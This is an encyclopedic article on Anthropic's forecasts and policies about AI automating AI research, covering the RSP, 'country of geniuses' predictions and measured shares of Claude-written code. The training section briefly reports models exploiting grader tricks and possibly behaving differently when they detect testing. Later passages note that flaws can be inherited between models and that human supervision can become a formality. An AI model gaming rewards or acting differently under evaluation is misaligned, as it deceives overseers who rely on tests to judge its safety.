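# Anthropic's statements and policies on automating AI research and alignment research

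## What Anthropic is and how a frontier model is built

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude family of models. Seven people founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a declared public purpose against shareholders' returns. That purpose, quoted in Willison (2026) from the certificate of incorporation, is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

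Anthropic holds that AI is taking over the work of building AI, and that AI should also do much of the work of making AI safe. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from inside the company, and outsiders can check little of it. So it helps to know who is making a claim, and in what kind of document, before looking at the numbers.

### Who speaks for Anthropic, and how far the words bind it

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but the founders kept control. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trust has five members with no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Ordinary shareholders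 cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so a founder's essay is a better guide to what Anthropic will do than the same essay by a hired executive would be. But the company is also under financial pressure to build better models to sell. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing.

Five people matter here, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists four of them as founders. Dario Amodei writes long essays on his own website, where the company's forecasts and its case for slowing down mostly appear first. Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on automated AI development. A month earlier, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic had promised to publish more about how AI tools were speeding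 up its own work. Jared Kaplan was chief scientist when he spoke to the press about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Sam McCandlish, who says he leads much of the company's safety work, answered for Anthropic when outside researchers examined its pace of development in November 2026. The fifth, Jan Leike, co-led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling very capable AI. He joined Anthropic in 2024 and writes mainly about alignment research.

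Amodei said in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

In the more formal Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic ties safeguards to its models' capabilities. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under third-level protections without the full definition it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated", and the company pointed to the broader fourth-level thresholds in the newer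 version.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, with sections on a safety roadmap, periodic Risk Reports and outside review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That description seems about right for the safeguards but understates the value of the reporting, because a Risk Report on the overall danger from Anthropic's models is due every three to six months, and outsiders can test what it says. System cards similarly give the results of a single model's capability and safety tests when it is released, but they include no promise about the next model.

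Securities filings carry the most legal weight. Anthropic made its registration statement, the S-1, public on 26 October 2026, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. That liability gives companies a reason to list every conceivable danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, as saying that long risk sections are common. Anthropic's lawyers may have included a risk because they could not rule it out, so its inclusion is only weak evidence that Anthropic expects it to happen.

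The documents also conflict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as telling investors that slowing down has to happen across the industry, and that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" without making this conditional on the rest of the industry, in a message reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The six-week delay he announced eleven days later is better evidence than either text because it requires some sacrifice from the company, though a small one.

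METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") does much of the outside checking. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It measures what AI agents can do on a computer, and it developed an early version of the idea behind policies such as the RSP, that a developer should scale its safeguards to measured capabilities. Donations fund METR. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies.

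METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of the February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey. METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent. For METR's November 2026 study, Anthropic opened internal data and let its researchers be interviewed, then redacted much of the result. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details would help others go faster.

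### The stages of making a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers build one in four stages, which overlap in practice.

Pretraining comes first and uses enormous amounts of text and computing. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights, which start out random. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the average surprise at the token that really came next:

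loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 10%, the loss at that position is about 2.3; at 90%, it is about 0.1. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning. The trained network is good at continuing a document but unreliable at following instructions.

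Reinforcement learning trains this network to do tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores each attempt. Automatic tests may grade code, and another model may grade conduct against written criteria. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use this stage to shape behaviour as well as skill. A well-known weakness is that the model learns whatever the grader rewards, including tricks that score well without doing the task properly.

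Developers test a model during and after training to see what it can do, whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it acts against instructions. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which the company calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Some abilities may also come to light only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain the model, according to a passage of the S-1 cited in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

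Deployment means putting the model to use, with safeguards around it. One trained model can become two products. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same underlying model. It says Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

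Anthropic's own staff also use its models, often before anyone else, so the models that speed up the company's research may be ones that no customer has seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three such models in its November study, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi stresses that an observer who looks only at public releases can miss part of the acceleration.

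### The Claude models

Claude models come in classes, of which Haiku is the small, cheap one and Sonnet is in the middle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes that model as close to Opus 4.8 in performance, at a lower price. Opus was the top class until Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Goldstein (2026) discusses this episode in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September pair, which again share a model. The latest pair is dated 9 November on Anthropic's *Announcements* page.

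| Model | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Public; first model under third-level protections |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Public |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Public |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026; staff had it by March | Restricted |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | By June 2026 | Public |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Public |
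| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Public |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Public |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
| Models 2, 3 and 4 | Training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026 | Internal and unreleased when METR reported on 5 November |

### Where AI can take over a step

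All of this work is AI R&D. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divides it into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to try next. Every stage involves both kinds of work. Pretraining needs engineers to keep a run going across thousands of chips and researchers to decide what text goes into it. In reinforcement learning, building the grader is largely engineering, while deciding what to reward is research.

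Tasks of both kinds differ in how much the person assigning them has already decided. Anthropic illustrates this with the stages of a career. A new employee gets a broken export button to fix. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and has to design the approach. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 Claude could find its own method for solving an underspecified engineering problem and could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it was still much weaker at choosing goals.

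Claude took over one such step when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave it access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the job would normally take two to three days. This is a single case that the company chose, and crashes are a relatively easy problem for an AI agent because it is obvious when they stop.

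Speeding up some steps does not speed up the whole by as much. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If, for illustration, AI did 80% of the work ten times faster and people did the rest at the old speed, the whole would go about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only 5 times faster, because the human share would take as long as before. This effect has appeared at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of it.

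AI research can be automated to three degrees, which differ in how much people still do. With *assistance*, a person does the task and the AI supplies pieces of it, as when programmers in 2023 copied short snippets from a chatbot. With *supervised tasks*, a person sets the goal and judges the result, while an AI agent works for hours at a time, planning, writing and running code, and perhaps handing parts of the job to other agents. With *full recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. In June Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

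The line between supervised tasks and full recursive self-improvement is less clear than the definitions suggest. If people approve every step but can no longer understand what they are approving, their supervision is mostly a formality.

AI can accelerate development before the work is fully automated. According to The Indian Express, METR found in November that development at Anthropic was running at about twice the pace of a year earlier, even though people still directed the work and much of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant. McCandlish relayed METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Critics had been unimpressed by the company's June essay. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, on a "hype train" that all the big AI companies were boarding. METR's finding counters the suspicion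 that nothing was speeding up, but it doesn't settle whether AI development will ever be fully automated.

### Alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to check that they do. Researchers design training that discourages deception, build tests meant to catch models misbehaving, and study a model's internal workings for signs of what drives its answers.

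Day to day, alignment research is much like the rest of AI R&D. It also involves training models, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. An agent that can run a reinforcement learning experiment to make a model better at programming can also run one to make it more honest, because both take mostly the same skills. The same automation could therefore speed up both capabilities and safety work, and the case for having AI do alignment research starts from this point.

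The two kinds of work also compete for the same chips and people, and a company that automates research must still decide how to divide them. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times. As part of the delay to its next model, the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models) to projects that include alignment, Rojas reports. If agents cut the computing power needed for every experiment to a tenth and safety's share stayed at 6%, safety and other AI research would each get ten times as many experiments.

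Some results are also harder to check than others. Anyone can measure whether a program runs faster, but a model that passes more honesty tests may be more honest or may have become better at recognising tests. If AI systems build their successors, an error of this kind can pass from one model to the next. Anthropic warned investors in the S-1 that such inherited flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports.

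## The forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Anthropic's forecasts about AI doing research go back to *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei's essay about the good that AI might do. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which science defeats most diseases within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI". Because that period starts when powerful AI arrives, Amodei had to define the term. He prefers it to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and weighed down by science fiction.

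### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei has in mind a model probably similar in form to today's language models, though it could also be several models working together. It has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch.
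- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and work on it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
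- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, and the model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or together as colleagues would.

He summed up the list as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The number of copies depends on chips, and Amodei based it on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. Models had roughly reached the forecast speed by 2024. He noted that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. So the main uncertainty in the forecast is ability, above all whether a model can outthink Nobel laureates in most fields and work alone for weeks.

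Anthropic (2025) used a looser definition in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That definition only requires the system to match a Nobel laureate in most disciplines, and it omits the number of copies and their speed.

### What a million copies would add up to

If one million copies ran at ten times human speed, they would match the output of ten million people. A person works about 2,000 hours a year and a chip can run for all 8,760, so their output could equal that of about 44 million full-time workers.

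In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd estimates that an H100, a widely used AI chip, can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. He puts the chip's rental price at around $2 an hour, so ten million such workers would need a million chips and about $17.5 billion a year. Powerful AI would probably cost more to run than GPT-5, perhaps much more.

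Todd also thinks that all the world's computing power could run only about 100 million workers at GPT-5's level. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who take ten actions for every one of ours. Taken literally, that equals 500 million workers, five times Todd's total. Amodei meant it as a thought experiment for about 2027, and the supply of chips is growing, but a single datacenter will not be able to run that many workers any time soon.

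The multiplication also leaves out everything research needs besides thinking. A chip running a copy of the model can't also run the experiment that copy designed. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. If a project takes one month of thinking and three months of training runs that must be done in sequence, thinking ten times faster cuts it from four months to 3.1. Extra copies can't shorten this project, though they can start others.

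Amodei makes a similar point about science in general. Cells grow at their own pace, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials must meet legal requirements. He doubts that superhuman intelligence would help particle physicists much, except by speeding up work on a bigger accelerator, because they already have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He expects greater intelligence to have a large effect where discoveries don't depend on one another. He guesses that many more talented researchers could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast as they are made now.

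Amodei discussed AI that builds better AI only in a footnote in the 2024 essay. He thought it would probably happen but would have a smaller effect than people imagine, because all the other limits would remain. By January 2026, it was one of his main reasons for expecting powerful AI soon.

### How the date has changed

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it might take much longer. He did not attach a probability to that date. In February 2025, in a statement that Anthropic published after the AI Action Summit in Paris, he gave a range: "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The 2030 limit is the bolder claim, because it leaves almost no room for progress to stall.

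In its submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic stated that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029, and that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post announcing the submission, Anthropic was more confident about the earlier date, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, where he had written only that it could happen.

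Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared Anthropic's wordings of the forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). Some sounded to him like a probability above 50% and others like one above 25%, so he assumed 50% for the sake of argument. He knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. He knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected it so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. The forecast was the company's position, but this suggests it was not a consensus among its researchers.

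Anthropic made a related promise to customers in February 2025, when *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a model and a tool that lets programmers delegate engineering tasks. The company's roadmap had Claude first assist people, then collaborate with them, then pioneer. The blog post *claude 3.7 sonnet and claude code*, by nihaljn, gives 2027 as the year for "Claude pioneers". The Decoder reported that the company predicted Claude would find "breakthrough solutions" by then. Pioneering is a much lower bar than powerful AI, since it would arguably take only a few breakthroughs in one field, while powerful AI has to outdo the best people in most fields.

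In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" of it arriving in that time and a "very strong chance" within the next few years. He presented the one-to-two-year figure as what he had written in 2024. But two years from October 2024 is October 2026, and two years from January 2026 is January 2028, so the end of the range moved fifteen months later.

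Some press coverage dropped Amodei's hedges. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Amodei, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and called this perhaps his most explicit prediction yet. Axios attributed to him a "strong belief" that the world would face the country of geniuses within a year or two. Another Fortune article (2026) stayed closer to the essay, writing that such systems "may materialize" that soon. Fortune judged his past predictions largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive and less reliable about their effects. Amodei himself thinks that many of the social consequences could come a few years after the technology.

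Early in 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin of error is respectable for a long-range forecast, but it is as long as the whole period covered by a forecast of one to two years.

In *Import AI 455*, a May issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) put the chance that AI will be capable of full recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He gave about 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark wrote that he had come to this view reluctantly and from public information. The odds are his own, and Anthropic has not adopted them.

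These odds also fit badly with the company's forecast. Greenblatt assumes that powerful AI would be able to do AI R&D without people. If he is right, powerful AI can't be more likely by a given date than automated AI R&D. Clark's 30% would then be the most he could give to powerful AI by 2027, far below the probability that "we expect" implies. Greenblatt reports that Clark still roughly stood by the official date in September 2025, so the odds look like a partial retreat.

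### Why Amodei expects it soon

Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He argues that capabilities have risen smoothly for a decade, despite headlines about stalls and breakthroughs. In January 2026, he wrote that if this continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

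A smooth curve doesn't show where on it powerful AI lies. METR's time horizon makes the argument more concrete. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026 Anthropic cited horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. It put the doubling time at roughly four months. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

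horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows from 12 hours in February 2026 to 96 hours in February 2027, more than two working weeks. Anthropic accordingly wrote that AI could take on weeks-long tasks in 2027. Tasks that take a full working year, about 2,000 hours, would be possible in the summer of 2028, or in 2030 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

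It isn't clear which of these lengths would amount to powerful AI. A system that fails half of its week-long tasks is a poor substitute for an employee. Todd notes that many people expect the horizon to grow ever faster, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his essay made the good point that junior programmers who handle a few weeks' work well aren't necessarily ready to plan a project of a million lines of code.

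Anthropic concedes that the exponential growth in AI capabilities may turn out to be an S-curve, which flattens. More computing power and data might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher, and energy or chips could run short. The company considers a stall unlikely because it hasn't yet seen progress slow on any capability it measures.

In his January essay, Amodei described a feedback loop in addition to the trend. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, so each model helps the company build the next one faster. He wrote that the loop might be only one to two years from the point where "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next".

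The main dispute is over how much this loop speeds up AI progress. By Amdahl's law, making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. According to Todd, Greenblatt thought the true figure was around 1.6, which Todd calculates would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times faster. Even using its researchers' estimate, Anthropic expected AI progress to be less than twice as fast.

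Todd concluded that existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten that to one to two years. METR found in November that the pace had doubled, which suggests that his figure of 1.2 may have soon become outdated, although AI may not account for all of the increase.

### Greenblatt's test of the forecast

Greenblatt thought AI progress was dangerous enough to prepare for, and that it would more likely than not produce powerful AI within ten years. But he gave Anthropic's date of early 2027 only about a 6% chance.

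To make the forecast testable, he listed what powerful AI should be able to do. It would do AI R&D without people, at least as fast as people do it. It could take over nearly all remote research at any one company or lab in most scientific fields. It could also do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously cannot do these things at the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as wrong.

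Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt constructed some. He shortened the schedule of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, to about 60% of its length and worked backwards from March 2027.

| Date | What AI would have to do for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027 | Speed of research engineers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Starting point | 1.3 times normal |
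| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Do all or nearly all research engineering | Not needed |
| February 2027 | Do all or nearly all AI R&D | Not needed |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower, so December 2026 would look roughly like the March row. His main evidence was METR's trend, which pointed to a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, far from automating an engineer's whole job.

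He also gave reasons why even this trend might overstate AI's abilities. METR compares models with good engineers, while full automation requires beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. The last few skills that AI lacks may be the slowest to train. He estimated that if AI made engineers ten times faster, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%. Powerful AI could arrive one to four years after engineering is automated.

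The objection Greenblatt took most seriously was that the trend in METR's data had too short a history to extrapolate reliably. AI agents could barely do software engineering eighteen months before he wrote, and every known benchmark seemed likely to be saturated within a year or two. Greenblatt accepted that this made him less certain, and he put the chance that AI would speed up engineers more than tenfold by the end of 2026 at about 15%.

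The objection turned out to be a good one, since in spring 2026 the fast schedule matched events better than its critic's slow one. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by March 2026, and METR found that it could work for at least 16 hours, the level that the trend had projected for December. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to allow for the messier tasks inside an AI company, which still leaves eight hours, or one working day, as in the March row. His estimate of 1.6 for the productivity gain is also not far from the 1.8 in that row.

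Progress seems to have fallen behind the schedule since then. The schedule has AI completing months of engineering work at a time in September and almost all engineering work in December, but in November people were still directing the work at Anthropic. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was too slow, but he may well be right that powerful AI is unlikely by early 2027. He had written that even if the schedule's prediction for June came true, he would raise his odds of powerful AI by then only to about 15%. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by December, he would still have thought that date less likely than not, since the system would still have to learn everything else.

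### Which properties systems have in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known system meets the whole definition. The case is strongest for speed, since the models of 2024 already read and wrote far faster than people. A short notice in an AGI journal, Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), accepts that AI is faster in some domains but cites real-time learning as a counterexample. If Todd's estimate for GPT-5 is roughly right, there are also enough chips to run millions of copies. It is less certain that one company could run millions of copies of a much larger model.

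Models can also use most of a remote worker's tools. They can browse, run programs, operate a computer and control laboratory equipment that someone has connected to it. But Amodei's definition requires them to do all this better than the most capable humans, and the journal notice describes tool use only as "well in progress". It also lists coordinating many copies as a remaining obstacle. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents shared findings while working in parallel on a research problem, but on a much smaller scale than the "country" Amodei forecasts.

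AI models now routinely work alone for hours, and in June Anthropic thought they might be able to do tasks that take a person days before the end of the year. Tasks lasting weeks remain a prediction for 2027. Greenblatt points out that Amodei may mean either tasks that would take a person weeks or tasks that the AI itself would work on for weeks. The second is much harder, because a fast model could do several weeks of human work in a few days.

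The evidence is most mixed on intellect. Amodei's first example was proving unsolved theorems, and AI systems now do this. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that Physical Superintelligence, an AI science startup, proved a conjecture in quantum physics, and he thinks such results are rapidly becoming unremarkable. But Amodei's standard was AI smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, and a laureate is valuable largely for knowing which problems to work on. By Anthropic's own account, Claude was still weak at that in June.

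Amodei thinks AI's uneven skills may not matter for long, because models are improving fairly uniformly at everything. Anthropic similarly suggests that research taste could be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then learns, as happened with explaining jokes. That may be right, but AI would have to close these gaps within a few months for the March 2025 forecast to come true.

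## How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Amodei has also made a forecast about programming alone, and enough time has passed to check it. On 10 March 2025, at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, its president asked him what AI would do to jobs. According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within "three to six months". He added that after twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

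He expected programmers to keep choosing the overall design, fitting new code to other people's code and judging whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as it was bad at these things, but that it would eventually learn to do them too.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced", and its photo caption omitted the "may" from his twelve-month prediction.

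The six months ended on 10 September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude really wrote 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said that this was true on many teams but not uniformly.

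The claim was reported more widely than the correction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used the company-wide version in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In the article, Amodei says that teams had become roughly ten times more productive and that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code needs at least as many engineers as before.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made a stronger claim about his own work. In January 2026 he said he had written no code in more than two months, and that on two consecutive days he had submitted 22 and 27 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to shared code), all written by Claude (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). By June he had gone eight months without writing code (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*).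 There is no particular reason to doubt him, but his experience is a poor guide to the average engineer's because he built the tool, Anthropic sells it, and he is probably among its heaviest users.

### What a share of code measures

A company keeps the code for its products and training systems in a shared codebase. An engineer proposes a change and merges it if it passes checks by other people or programs. Engineers also write a lot of code they never merge, such as a script that draws one chart or starts one experiment. AI is especially good at this sort of code, so counting it raises AI's share.

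The share is

AI's lines / (AI's lines + all other lines)

Claude's share of the code can reach 90% in two different ways. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 90 of those lines, she saves most of the time she spent typing. If she still writes all 100 herself and Claude adds 900 lines of charts and small tools, the share is also 90%, but her old work takes as long as before. In that case, whether she is more productive depends on how useful the extra 900 lines are.

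The blogger John Gruber revisited Amodei's prediction a year later in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He thought AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code by then, but called the prediction "facile" because much of that code was for apps and services that nobody would have written without AI.

### The figures since 2025

Greenblatt tried to determine the number in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the prediction. He used private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public remarks. Anthropic published its own measurement in June 2026 and a newer one in its S-1 in October.

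| Date | Code in the count | Claude's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Merged lines | Low single digits | Anthropic's measurement |
| October 2025 | Merged lines | About 50% | Greenblatt's estimate |
| October 2025 | All useful code, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Greenblatt's estimate |
| May 2026 | Merged lines | More than 80% | Anthropic's measurement |
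| June 2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more | Estimate by Anthropic's leaders |
| September 2026 | "Contributions" to the codebase | More than 90% | Anthropic's S-1 |

The two figures in the June essay are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the leaders' estimate in its headline, but the article also gives the measured figure, which covers only lines that engineers merged into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude.

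Anthropic gives two reasons to think 80% is too low. Its system for attributing lines misses some of what Claude wrote, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person typed.

The newest figure is higher but vaguer. Anthropic reported in its S-1 that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't state how much of Claude's code people had to touch up first. Anthropic warns investors that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. A number in a prospectus still deserves more trust than a remark in an interview, but this one may not measure the same thing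 as the June figure.

### How the prediction turned out

Greenblatt chose the more charitable reading of Amodei's prediction, that it was about Anthropic. If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was wrong by a wide margin. Greenblatt counted code that employees wrote or could plausibly have written, preferably measured by what they merged, and left out code that models produce during their own training.

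By that standard the prediction still failed, since Claude was writing only about half of the merged lines a month after the deadline. It had come true on a minority of teams. It had perhaps also come true if all useful code was counted, including throwaway scripts, but Greenblatt doubted that listeners would have understood Amodei that way.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed how they used Claude Code (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and they mostly kept design and strategy for themselves. Claude Code was taking about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, twice as many as six months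 earlier.

These numbers are rough. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had people estimate from memory, in bands of 20 percentage points, how much they had used AI a year earlier. It also asked for their names, which gave employees some reason to sound enthusiastic about the company's product. Even so, they reported a gain of 50%, far below the tenfold gain that Amodei described that autumn, and only 14% claimed to have more than doubled their output.

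In the study, engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. Pull requests vary in size, but counting them doesn't rely on engineers' memories.

Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that Claude would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, which is 9 to 15 months after Amodei's prediction. Anthropic's measured share was above 80% in the 14th month after the prediction and above 90% in the 18th. Given the gaps in attribution, Claude may have passed 90% of merged code within Greenblatt's window or shortly after it. So Amodei was right about the direction but roughly nine months to a year too early. That isn't a terrible miss for a forecast that many programmers found absurd at the time. His twelve-month prediction did about as well. A share a little above 80% in May 2026 isn't "essentially all", but he had said only that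 it might happen.

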